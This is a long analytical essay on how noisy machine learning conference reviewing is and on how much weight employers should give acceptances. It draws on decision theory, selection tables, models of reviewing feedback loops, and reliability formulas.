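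Two people choosing at random would disagree half of the time. If judgments are normally distributed, disagreement in a third of cases means that two co-authors' opinions of the difference between two papers correlate at about 0.5. NeurIPS committees' average scores correlate at a similar 0.55 and 0.59, so knowing a paper well doesn't seem to make people agree much more about it. The comparison is rough, because papers by the same people may be more alike than papers in general.

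The figure for agreement between reviewers and authors covers only pairs in which one paper was accepted and the other rejected, and the papers in those pairs should differ more than most. Two co-authors would probably agree more often on such pairs than on their joint papers in general, so the figures don't show that reviewers agree with authors as well as co-authors agree with each other.

Rastogi and colleagues suggest that judging papers may be a task "with no objectively right answer". Their survey can't establish this, because co-authors who disagree might be judging the same order of merit imperfectly, or they might value different things and rank the papers correctly by their own standards. Asking the same people again some months later would be one way to find out. If each person repeated their own ranking but still disagreed with their co-authors, the disagreement would come from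 different values rather than mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that more than one standard is involved. In 7% of responses, authors thought reviewers were more likely to reject the better of their two papers, so they distinguished merit from what reviewers like. The 2014 form also had a separate question about impact, because a technically strong paper may lead to no further work and a flawed one may open up a new direction. The papers themselves don't determine how to weigh quality against impact, so a funder who wants new directions and an employer who wants careful experimenters could reasonably rank the same two papers in opposite orders.

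### Errors that reviewers miss

Correctness is less subjective. A proof is either valid or invalid, so a researcher can plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers find.

The best-known trial of this kind comes from medicine. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers received three clinical trial reports, each containing nine major errors inserted by the researchers, and found an average of only 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* identifies them as reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, and gives averages between 2.58 and 3.0 for the three reports. Reviewers did no better with real faults in a study cited by *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, where they noticed a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

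If each of three reviewers independently had a 29% chance of spotting an error, at least one of them would find it 64% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to spot tends to be hard for the others. Medical results also don't transfer directly to machine learning, where the errors are often in proofs or code. But there is little reason to expect NeurIPS reviewers to do much better, since the conference lets them say they are fairly confident without checking the mathematics.

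Many errors reach print. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The model flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. It flagged a potentially substantive mistake, one that might change a result or mislead readers, in 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 23.8% of the ICLR papers. In one ICLR 2020 paper, a single error invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

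The researchers checked 316 flags by hand and confirmed 83%. The flags came from papers with at least one flag for a substantive mistake, so the confirmation rate may differ for other papers. The checker's classification of which mistakes were substantive also differed from people's. In a separate test, the checker found only 60% of the errors that the researchers planted, so it probably missed many others. The percentages are best read as rough estimates.

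Flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and the increase remained when the checker was given only the first ten pages of each paper.

These results show that acceptance doesn't guarantee correctness. Bianchi and colleagues didn't check rejected papers, so we can't tell from the results whether accepted papers are more likely to be correct than rejected ones. If rejected papers had substantive mistakes twice as often, acceptance would be useful evidence of correctness despite the errors in accepted papers. Newer checkers would make this comparison easier. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found 77% and 81% of the errors planted in machine learning papers.

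### The proposal to publish refutations

Machine learning conferences have no good way to correct a paper after accepting it. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the largest ones have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no procedure for attaching a correction. Authors can withdraw a published paper but rarely do, and nobody can make them. Critics can write blog posts or use social media, but an author can ignore them until people lose interest.

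Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track to review and publish criticism of earlier papers. Their examples include two papers that won awards at ICML. One, from 2022, claimed that a method of condensing training data protects privacy. Critics replied that the method did no better than a naive baseline, and that one of the paper's proofs assumed something stronger than its conclusion. The other, from 2023, presented a new optimisation method, but a critic argued that its main contribution was already eight years old.

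Citation counts don't reliably expose such problems either. The paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. A critique of another well-known paper has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. Employers and funders who care about soundness therefore can't simply replace acceptances with citation counts.

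Schaeffer and colleagues consider better reviewing an impractical alternative to a new track because unpaid reviewers have a few weeks and little incentive to dig deeply, while submissions grow faster than the supply of qualified people. Serious flaws often take longer than a few weeks to find and demonstrate.

The case for some correction mechanism is strong, but the examples don't show how common serious errors are. Schaeffer and colleagues chose them because they were striking, and award-winning papers attract more scrutiny than most. They also wrote several of the critiques they cite, including the one of the 2023 award winner, and they acknowledge that many of their anecdotes probably have two sides. A refutation could be wrong too, and volunteers with limited time would have to review it. This would be easier than ordinary reviewing in one respect, because they would have a specific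 claim to check instead of having to search a whole paper for an error that may not be there.

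## When a noisy signal should decide anything

A noisy signal can improve a decision if the person deciding gives it the right weight. The case against acceptances rests on the premise that careers should not depend heavily on something partly random, which is therefore false when stated that broadly. But people can give a signal the wrong weight, and heavy use can make it less informative.

### Why free evidence doesn't hurt a careful user

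In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Suppose someone must choose between acts Aⱼ, such as hiring or not hiring, without knowing which hypothesis Hᵢ is true. Act Aⱼ has utility uᵢⱼ if Hᵢ is true. Without more evidence, the best choice has an expected utility of

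maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

If the person can first make an observation with possible results Eₖ, the expected utility is

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

In the first case the person picks the same act whatever the result, and in the second they can pick a different act for each result. Choosing separately can't lower the total, because the person can still pick the same act every time. It raises the total only if some result would change the choice. The proof holds even if the evidence is unreliable.

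Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. One of her examples is a photographer deciding whether to travel on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. Even a mediocre forecast is worth a glance if it might predict weather bad enough to keep the photographer at home.

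Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, studied the related question of when one signal is better than another. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one signal is at least as informative as another if everyone who updates correctly can do at least as well with it, whatever they are deciding. This is true exactly when adding randomness to the first signal could produce the second. For example, suppose a clerk sometimes reverses a perfect committee's verdicts at random. The more often the clerk does this, the less useful the verdicts are, until they are no better than coin tosses. Even then, they do no harm to someone who knows they are random. Noise is therefore a reason to give a signal less weight, but only a signal that is all noise should get none.

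Blackwell's result is also relevant to proposals for more grades of acceptance. In *Focus Groups and Academic Reviews*, Stanton doubts that lower tiers would help authors much, because they wouldn't tell employers that a paper deserves attention. That may be true, but a lower tier, like published scores, would give careful readers information they could always ignore.

Good's theorem assumes that getting the evidence takes no money or effort, that the person updates correctly, and that looking does not affect the facts that determine which act is best. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Looking at acceptances takes almost no money or effort, but the other two conditions are more doubtful. A busy committee may misjudge the evidence, and researchers change what they submit when they know that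 employers count acceptances.

### An employer who hires above 50%

Suppose an employer believes that 20% of candidates are strong and hires anyone whose chance of being strong is above 50%. Suppose also that each acceptance multiplies a candidate's odds of being strong by 3.3. At NeurIPS in 2021, acceptance by one committee raised a paper's odds of acceptance by the other committee by that factor. Nobody has measured the factor for candidates' ability, and it could well be lower.

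The odds start at 0.25 to 1. One acceptance raises them to 0.83 to 1, and two independent acceptances raise them to 2.7 to 1.

| What the employer knows | Chance that the candidate is strong | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | Don't hire |
| One paper, rejected | 13% | Don't hire |
| One paper, accepted | 45% | Don't hire |
| Two papers, both accepted | 73% | Hire |

A single acceptance more than doubles the chance that a candidate is strong, but this employer would turn the candidate down with or without it. The value of information is the expected gain from using a signal to make a decision, so a signal that can't change the decision has no value, however much it changes the employer's opinion.

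A 50% threshold implies that an employer gains as much from a strong hire as it loses from a weak one, and that amount counts as one unit here. Suppose 100 candidates have each submitted two papers, and 20 of the candidates are strong. At the NeurIPS acceptance rates of 49% for strong candidates and 15% for the rest, about 4.9 strong candidates and 1.8 others will have both papers accepted. Hiring all of them brings a net gain of about 3.1 units, whereas hiring nobody brings none. An employer who could identify every strong candidate would gain 20 units, so the two acceptance decisions provide about 15% of the value of perfect knowledge.

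One acceptance can also be quite useful for a lower-stakes decision, such as whom to interview, even though it was worthless for hiring. Suppose the employer has time to interview ten of the 100 candidates. Ten chosen at random would include two strong ones, but ten chosen from those with an accepted paper would include four or five.

#### Higher stakes

Raising the stakes doesn't make the noisy signal less useful. If every gain and loss becomes a hundred times larger, the 50% threshold stays the same, and the two verdicts become worth a hundred times as much, as does any further evidence, such as a second interview or a careful reading of the candidate's papers. An employer with a lot at stake should therefore spend more on evidence and still use the verdicts, which are free.

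Stakes do change the threshold when they are lopsided. An employer should hire if the chance of a strong candidate exceeds

loss from a weak hire / (gain from a strong hire + loss from a weak hire).

If a weak hire costs three times what a strong one gains, the threshold is 75%, and two acceptances, at 73%, are no longer enough. People who say a decision is too important for such weak evidence probably have a case like this in mind. Acceptances can't settle it alone, but the candidate at 73% now needs only a little more supporting evidence, far less than the one at 20%.

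#### Value is not the same as bits

The number of bits in a signal is a poor guide to its value for a particular decision. Suppose 10% of strong candidates and 1% of the others have won a certain award. Winning it multiplies the odds that a candidate is strong by ten, which raises the probability from 20% to 71%, enough for this employer to hire them. Because so few people win the award, knowing whether a candidate has won it provides only about 0.03 bits about strength on average. The verdict on one paper provides about 0.07 bits but never changes this employer's decision. Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank these two signals, since someone with a lower hiring threshold could prefer the verdict.

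### How a noisy signal does harm

Good's theorem does not apply to an employer who gives acceptances the wrong weight. Suppose the employer in the example believes that an acceptance multiplies the odds by 10 when the true figure is 3.3. Every candidate with one accepted paper then appears to have a 71% chance of being strong, and the employer hires them all. Out of 100 candidates, the employer hires about 10 strong ones and 12 weak ones, for a net loss of two units. This employer would have done better to ignore acceptances. Whether acceptances help or hurt in practice therefore depends on how people actually weigh them, which is an empirical question.

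#### Failing to shrink towards the average

An unusually high score is usually partly luck, so the best estimate of what lies behind it is closer to the average. Truman Kelley's formula, which Brennan and Lee (2022) give in a report on educational testing, is

estimate = (1 − *r*) × group average + *r* × observed score,

where *r* is the reliability of the score. With the 2021 NeurIPS reliability of 0.586, a paper with an average score of 7 at a conference where papers average 5 has an estimated shared quality of 0.414 × 5 + 0.586 × 7, or about 6.2. Someone who took the 7 at face value would overestimate the paper's lead over an average one by 70%.

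Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the papers if every score is equally reliable, but it can when some scores rest on less evidence. A single review is less reliable than an average of three, with a reliability of about 0.32 if the 0.586 came from committees of three. So a paper with one review of 8 has an estimate of about 6.0 and should rank slightly below the paper whose three reviews averaged 7.

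The formula doesn't determine which group's average to use. An employer could shrink each candidate's estimate towards the average for all applicants, or towards the average for applicants from the same university. If universities differ, the second estimate may be more accurate, but it would again favour a candidate from a famous university over another with the same record, so the choice involves fairness as well as accuracy.

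#### Counting the same luck twice

The example above required two *independent* acceptances, but a CV often contains several items that result from one lucky acceptance. A student gets a paper into NeurIPS, wins an internship largely because of it, and then receives a letter of recommendation that praises both. An employer who multiplies the odds by 3.3 for the paper and again for the internship would conclude that the candidate has a 73% chance of being strong. If the internship's selectors looked only at the acceptance, the chance is still 45%, because the internship adds no new evidence.

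Citations can cause the same mistake, because a paper may gain some of them by being accepted. A second accepted paper on the same fashionable subject can too. Its reviewers may share the enthusiasm that got the first one accepted, even if they are different people, and adding more reviewers doesn't cancel out a preference they share.

#### Cutoffs on a single signal

Every hiring decision needs a threshold on the total evidence, but a cutoff on one noisy input prevents the other evidence from counting. For example, a rule requiring two acceptances would exclude a candidate with one acceptance and an excellent letter that doubles the odds, even though that candidate has a 62% chance of being strong. The same rule would pass a candidate with two acceptances and a worrying letter that divides the odds by four, whose chance is only 40%.

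On average, though, using cutoffs can lower the success rate of the people selected by a fairly small amount. personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to a software package for personnel selection, gives an example with two tests that correlate with later success at 0.40 and 0.35 and with each other at 0.30. Half of the applicants would succeed if hired. If applicants must score in the top half on both tests, 30% get through and 70.5% of those succeed. Choosing the same number of people by the best weighted sum of the two scores would raise the success rate only to about 72%. An employer might reasonably accept that loss for a rule that is simple and hard to bend. The loss grows when the cutoff applies to a much weaker signal than the ones it overrides.

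#### Crowding out better evidence

A list of acceptances takes a minute to read and a paper takes hours, so employers who are short of time may stop at the list and not read the papers, which are the better signal.

Employers would do better to use the publication list to choose whose work to read. Suppose that reading a candidate's work carefully gives a favourable or unfavourable impression as informative as one more conference verdict. For someone with one accepted paper, a favourable impression raises the chance from 45% to 73% and changes the decision. For someone whose only paper was rejected, it raises the chance from 13% to 33%, which isn't enough to change the decision. For someone with two acceptances, an unfavourable impression lowers the chance from 73% to 62%, so the employer would hire anyway. Reading of this kind is therefore useful only for candidates near the threshold. A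 more thorough assessment could change the decision for the others too, which is one more reason to pay for it when the stakes are high.

### Choosing a few people from many

A weak predictor is most useful to an employer with many applicants and few places. In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that give the share of selected applicants who will succeed. The calculation needs three inputs: the base rate (the share of all applicants who would succeed), the selection ratio (the share the employer takes) and the validity of the predictor. If the predictor X and later performance Y follow bell curves, the success rate is

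P(Y ≥ *y* and X ≥ *x*) / P(X ≥ *x*),

where *x* is the score needed for selection and *y* is the performance that counts as success. For a validity of 0.35, the formula gives:

| Share of applicants selected | Success rate if 50% of applicants would succeed | Success rate if 20% would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 23% |
| 50% | 61% | 28% |
| 20% | 70% | 36% |
| 5% | 78% | 45% |

An employer who hires 80% of applicants gains very little from this predictor. When strong applicants are rare, an employer who hires only the top 5% more than doubles the success rate, but more than half of those hires still don't succeed.

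The validity of 0.35 is only an illustration. The gains in the bottom row depend on a predictor that can pick out the top 5%, which acceptance can't do because it is a yes-or-no label. If a quarter of the applicants have an acceptance, employers and funders can use it to narrow the field to that quarter, but they need another way to choose among them.

Able applicants as a group are better off if the employer uses even this weak a predictor than if it chooses at random. Suppose half of the applicants would succeed and the employer takes the top fifth. The predictor gives places to 28% of those who would succeed, compared with 20% under a random draw and 40% if the employer chose perfectly. The other 72% don't get a place, so many able applicants will still have good reason to feel unlucky.

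### How use changes the signal

The reasoning so far treats the quality of the signal as fixed, but Raffel argues that employers' reliance on acceptances makes them noisy. If rewards depend on the number of acceptances and chance decides the middling cases, a researcher's best strategy is to write as many middling papers as possible and resubmit each until it gets in. With a 25% chance each time, a paper has a 68% chance of acceptance within four attempts. Overloaded reviewers, who know that many decisions depend on luck, fall back on questions such as whether the method beats the previous best result or looks sophisticated. This makes decisions more random, which makes submitting middling work even more attractive.

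Each step is plausible, but it isn't obvious how strong the loop is or whether it makes accepted papers worse. Bergstrom and Gross built a mathematical model of the process in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2025; published in PLOS Biology in 2026). They adapted it from a model of grant competitions by the economists Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani.

#### Screening and sorting

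In the model, each author has one paper and a rough idea of how good it is. An elite journal has room for a fixed share *k* of all papers. An author who submits loses *c*, which includes the delay if the journal rejects the paper, and gains *v* if the journal publishes it. Reviewers give the paper a score equal to its quality plus random error, and the journal accepts the highest-scoring papers until it is full.

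Authors submit if the expected reward covers the cost, so the least confident author who submits has a *c*/*v* chance of acceptance, where *c* is the cost of submitting and *v* is the value of publication. If publication is worth five times the cost, authors submit when their chance of acceptance is at least 20%, and if it is worth ten times the cost, when their chance is at least 10%.

An acceptance therefore depends on two separate judgments. Authors decide which papers are worth submitting, and reviewers choose among those. Bergstrom and Gross call the first step screening and the second sorting. The next table gives the solution of their equations for a journal with room for 20% of papers. In the first row, publication is worth five times the cost, and authors and reviewers are equally good judges of a paper. The last column compares the average quality of the published papers with that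 of the best 20%.

| Conditions | Authors who submit | Submissions accepted | Average quality, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55% | 37% | 76% |
| Reward for publication doubles | 74% | 27% | 73% |
| Reviewers' typical error doubles | 66% | 31% | 56% |

Doubling the reward gives reviewers a third more work but barely lowers the quality of the published papers, as long as the reviewers remain as accurate as before. The additional submissions are weaker on average, but some are good papers whose authors had underrated them. Bergstrom and Gross find that higher rewards can raise or lower published quality. The extra submissions help when reviewers are good judges of papers, but if authors judge their own work well, quality improves when they are more selective about what they submit.

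Noisier reviewing also draws in more papers. At a given standard, errors reduce the chances of strong papers more than those of borderline ones. The journal could not fill its pages if only the same authors submitted, so it has to make acceptance easier for borderline authors, and more of them submit.

The extra work may make reviewers less accurate, because editors must either ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less qualified people. If so, higher rewards bring more submissions, which make reviews noisier, and noisier reviews bring still more submissions. This process normally settles at a higher workload. Bergstrom and Gross consider a complete collapse, in which every author submits every paper, mathematically possible but unlikely.

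#### Resubmission

When several journals are equally prestigious, rejected authors can try another, much as machine learning researchers move between NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In Bergstrom and Gross's numerical example, with more journals, reviewers do more work and readers get somewhat better papers. The extra work is greater when reviews are noisy, because authors then learn less about their paper from a rejection and have less reason to give up.

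Suppose, as an extreme case, that authors know exactly how good their papers are and can resubmit without limit. Only those with the best papers submit, and all of those papers eventually get in. Reviewers' only role is to make the process too tedious for everyone else by rejecting papers. Acceptance would then be an excellent signal, even though each decision was noisy and most of the reviewing effort was wasted. Real authors are far less sure of their own papers, so this case doesn't describe NeurIPS, but it shows that noisy decisions don't necessarily mean bad selection.

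#### How well the loop fits machine learning

The model may understate the problem for conferences. It describes a journal with a fixed number of places, where more submissions raise the standard and discourage weaker authors. Machine learning conferences are closer to having a fixed acceptance rate. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions in both 2021 and 2025, although submissions more than doubled in that time. If the number of places grows with submissions, extra submissions do little to discourage weaker authors.

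Clear accepts became rarer in the ICLR ratings from 2023 to 2025, which supports one half of Raffel's loop. The ratings support the other half less well, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. Arbuzov and colleagues believe that reviewing may get worse as acceptance becomes a weaker credential, and that resubmitted papers add to the number of submissions, but they say public ratings can't test either idea. A test would need records of who reviews, how well they judge papers, and where authors send rejected papers next.

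ICLR 2027 tried to limit the number of submissions directly. It capped them at twenty per author, or one for an author who didn't supply an eligible reviewer. In the model's terms, the reviewer requirement makes submitting more burdensome. It also adds reviewers, which might weaken the loop too if they are competent. The cap of twenty is so high that it can affect only a few people.

### One employer and the whole field

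Bergstrom and Gross suggest several remedies, including paying reviewers and passing reviews on from one journal to the next. They also consider reducing *v*, the reward for publishing in a selective journal. Critics of using acceptances to judge researchers also want that reward reduced, but no single employer can do it. An employer who ignores acceptances loses some information about candidates, and researchers keep submitting as before because every other employer still counts acceptances. Raffel has considered removing publication venues from his website and CV, but recognises that this would probably have little effect.

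*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how much weight to give data that people can manipulate. In the model, a person's record is the sum of real quality and gaming, and people game more when decisions give the record more weight. A decision maker who expects no gaming gives the record a weight of, say, 1. People respond by gaming, which makes the record less informative, so the decision maker lowers the weight until it matches how informative the record now is, perhaps 0.7.

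Frankel and Kartik prove that the decision maker can do better by committing to an even lower weight, such as 0.6. The record then contains less gaming, so the most accurate weight would be higher than the one used, perhaps 0.75. Near 0.7, lowering the weight slightly barely reduces accuracy, and the drop in gaming more than makes up for the loss.

In a version of the model that fits these numbers, with gaming ability unrelated to real quality, taking the record at face value (a weight of 1) is only slightly better than ignoring it, with 87% of the average squared error. The error falls to 30% at a weight of 0.7, the best response for one employer, and to 27% at 0.6, the best policy for the field. The numbers are invented, and heavier gaming would justify a lower weight, but the best weight in this version never reaches zero.

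An employer competing with others for the same people can't profit from that commitment. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage, so a better outcome would require government intervention or an agreement between the banks. In machine learning, the equivalent might be a large funder, or a group of universities that agreed to give acceptances less weight.

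It is not clear that employers and funders should reward acceptance less. Frankel and Kartik assume that gaming produces nothing of value, but some of what researchers do to get a paper accepted, such as running another experiment or explaining a proof properly, makes the paper better. Bergstrom and Gross argued in earlier work that rewards for publication also encourage researchers to work hard and take risks, and protect their livelihoods when a project fails through bad luck. They say it "remains far from clear" whether science would benefit from smaller rewards.

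## What a record of acceptances tells an employer

An employer has to judge a researcher rather than a single paper, and most researchers have submitted several. Each paper's luck with its reviewers is mostly independent of the others', so a long enough record should be a good guide to a researcher even if each decision is noisy. The length needed depends on how much one researcher's papers have in common.

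### Averaging over several papers

Count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, and let *r* be the correlation between the outcomes of two papers by the same author. A fraction *r* of the variation in outcomes then comes from differences between authors. The remaining 1 − *r* comes from whatever changes from one paper to the next, including the reviewers. As with averaging reviewers' scores, averaging *n* papers shrinks only the 1 − *r*, to (1 − *r*)/*n*, so the reliability of the average is

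*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions, and here each paper is treated as a question.

| Papers submitted | Reliability if *r* = 0.1 | Reliability if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
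| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

An employer can learn quite a lot about an author from ten papers if *r* is 0.2, but a record of three papers is three-quarters noise if *r* is 0.1. The value of *r* matters as much as the length of the record, so *r* has to be estimated.

### How alike one author's papers are

Nobody appears to have measured *r* for conference acceptances. ICLR publishes rejected submissions as well as accepted ones, so researchers could measure it by comparing pairs of papers with the same first author. Until they do, the best available method is to estimate *r* from its components.

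The least certain part is the link between an author's ability and the quality of a given paper. Arbuzov and colleagues, who simulated limits on submissions, say nobody knows how strong this link is, and they try correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 between the lead author's ability and a paper's shared quality. If the correlation is 0.5, the qualities of two papers by the same lead author correlate at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Reviewers add noise, so if a committee's average score has a reliability of 0.586, as measured at NeurIPS in 2021, the two papers' scores correlate at only 0.15. Reducing the scores to accept or reject decisions, with a quarter of papers accepted, lowers the correlation to 0.08.

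| Correlation between ability and a paper's quality | Correlation between two papers' quality | Correlation between two papers' acceptances | Reliability of three papers | Reliability of ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

On these assumptions, *r* = 0.2 is optimistic and 0.1 is about in the middle. In the middle row, an author would need about 45 submissions for the record to reach a reliability of 0.8. An author whose first three papers were all accepted would have roughly a 41% chance with the next one, compared with 20% for an author whose first three were all rejected. This difference is real but much smaller than most people would guess from the two CVs.

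Citations suggest that the bottom row may be closer to the truth. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) treats the number of citations a paper gets in ten years as the product of a factor that belongs to the scientist and a luck factor drawn afresh for each paper. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variation in log citations can be split between the two factors. In theoretical computer science, luck accounts for 51.7% and the scientist for 48.3%, which implies that the log citations of two papers by one person correlate at about 0.48. If quality persisted from paper to paper as much as citations do, acceptances would correlate at about 0.17.

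But an author's fame, subject and collaborators also persist from paper to paper, and all of them attract citations. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) raises the possibility that some scientists keep producing highly cited work without unusual talent. Studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggest that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers, so papers that already have many citations collect more. Janosov and colleagues also studied only published papers, so their figure is not direct evidence about who gets rejected. It is stronger evidence that authors differ than that acceptances reveal the difference.

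Peer review is only part of the problem. Even if an employer knew the exact shared quality of three papers, the reliability in the middle row of the table would be only 0.5, because the quality of a researcher's papers varies. That is more than double the reliability with actual reviewing, but three papers would still not be enough to judge a researcher.

Noisier reviewing makes a record of acceptances less reliable. The first-round ratings for ICLR 2027 imply that ratings from two committees of three reviewers would correlate at about 0.42 instead of 0.586. If that carried over to the decisions, the reliability of a ten-paper record in the middle row would fall from 0.47 to 0.38.

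### Short records

Few job applicants have ten submissions behind them. Take two equally able candidates who have each submitted four papers, each with a 25% chance of acceptance:

| Acceptances out of four | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% |
| 1 | 42.2% |
| 2 | 21.1% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 0.4% |

Luck alone gives the two candidates different counts 68% of the time, and counts that differ by two or more 21% of the time. An employer who sees a gap that wide, such as two NeurIPS papers on one CV and none on another, will naturally think that the first candidate is better.

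When two candidates differ in ability, the abler one is more likely to have more acceptances if both have submitted many papers. In the middle row of the earlier table, a candidate one standard deviation above average in ability, which puts them in the top sixth, has about a 38% chance of acceptance per paper, compared with about 23% for an average candidate. With four submissions each, the abler candidate has more acceptances 53% of the time, the two tie 27% of the time, and the average candidate has more 20% of the time. With twenty submissions each, the abler candidate has more in nearly 80% of cases and fewer in about 12%.

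Cortes and Lawrence warn that publication counts for early-career researchers are "highly sensitive" to inconsistent reviewing, because these researchers have had less time to establish themselves in other ways. They see the same danger in companies, where conference papers have begun to count in performance reviews that cover a short period. Someone who submits three papers a year, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, will have no acceptances in 42% of years and two or more in 16%. A manager who judged that person by each year's acceptances would mostly be responding to chance.

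### Papers that never reach the CV

The calculations so far assume that the employer knows how many papers each candidate submitted. A CV lists only accepted papers, and the same list can mean quite different things depending on how many the candidate submitted.

In the earlier example of an employer choosing candidates, 20% were strong, strong candidates got 49% of their papers accepted and the others got 15%. For a candidate with two acceptances, the chance of being strong depends heavily on the number of submissions:

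| Papers submitted | Papers accepted | Chance that the candidate is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 49% |
| 6 | 2 | 26% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |

Two acceptances out of eight papers are evidence against a candidate, because a strong candidate would probably have had four. An employer may still value the productivity of someone who finished eight papers, but an acceptance count measures productivity only indirectly.

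An empty list of acceptances is just as ambiguous. A candidate who has never submitted a paper still has a 20% chance of being strong, because there is no evidence either way, while one who has had four papers rejected has a 3% chance. Neither has an acceptance to list on a CV, so a rule that requires one treats them the same. This matters most in admissions, where many able applicants have had no opportunity to write a paper.

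Arbuzov and colleagues cite conference figures showing that fewer than 0.2% of ICLR authors submitted more than 20 papers in one cycle. But moderate differences in the number of submissions, like those in the table, are enough to change what an acceptance count means.

Employers could sometimes recover the missing number from ICLR's public records. Those records are incomplete because some authors avoid conferences that publish rejections. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey of machine learning researchers, 28.4% of authors said they sometimes do. More than half of those who explained why mentioned resubmission bias, the tendency of reviewers to judge a paper more harshly when they know another conference rejected it. Others didn't want unfair criticism permanently attached to their paper. If employers began to look up rejections, more authors would have a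 reason to avoid these conferences.

Withdrawn papers are also missing from a CV. Arbuzov and colleagues report that authors withdrew 25.2% of the papers ICLR 2025 reviewed, up from 20.9% two years earlier. Most of the withdrawn papers had scores in the bottom half, so the missing papers are mostly ones that would have counted against their authors.

### What resubmission does to the signal

Authors can also resubmit a paper. Suppose a strong paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each conference, a weak one has a 10% chance, and each attempt is independent.

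| Attempts allowed | Strong papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 2.4 to 1 |

Each extra attempt makes an acceptance weaker evidence that a paper is strong, because it lowers the likelihood ratio, which is a strong paper's chance of acceptance divided by a weaker paper's. Resubmission helps researchers with strong papers, since nearly nine in ten of those papers get in within three attempts, but it also makes their acceptances harder to tell apart from lucky ones.

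The ratio also depends on who resubmits. If authors of weak papers give up after one rejection while authors of strong papers try up to three times, the ratio is almost 9 to 1, higher than for a single round. If authors of strong papers give up after one rejection and authors of weak papers keep trying, it falls below 2 to 1. Bergstrom and Gross's model gives a reason to expect the first case, because authors who think little of their own paper have less to gain from resubmitting it. Raffel expects something closer to the second, with authors resubmitting middling papers until they get lucky. Records of where each rejected paper was submitted next would settle the question, but they are not public.

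Different conferences' decisions on the same paper are only approximately independent. Tran and colleagues think conferences' different matching and bidding systems bring in different groups of reviewers, which would explain why many authors see their scores change so much from one conference to the next. Resubmitting a paper therefore gives it a new chance even if nothing in it has changed. Authors can also resubmit quickly. In 2014, the AAAI deadline came six days after the NeurIPS decisions.

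Resubmission sometimes corrects a mistaken rejection. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that won a best paper award at ICLR 2025, although its senior author said the key contributions had not changed significantly. An employer who saw only the rejection would have badly misjudged the paper. A single example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

### Dividing the credit

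Most machine learning papers have several authors, and each of them can list the same acceptance on their CV. The ICLR 2026 data collected for *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contain 112,580 author entries for about 19,000 submissions, or nearly six per paper.

One way to divide the credit is the harmonic rule, which Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, uses to design limits on submissions. The author in position *i* on a paper with *a* authors receives

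(1/*i*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*).

On a paper with six authors, the first receives 41% of the credit, the second 20%, the fourth 10% and the last 7%. Someone with two acceptances as first author would have more credit (0.82 papers' worth) than someone with five as fourth author (0.51), although a simple count of acceptances would rank them the other way round.

The rule matches surveys of how much credit people in several fields think each author deserves, which is not the same as how much each author contributed. In machine learning the last author is often the supervisor, who may have supplied the idea, and the rule would give that person the least credit. The rule is a useful correction to counting every paper as one, but an employer would learn more by asking the candidate and a co-author who did what.

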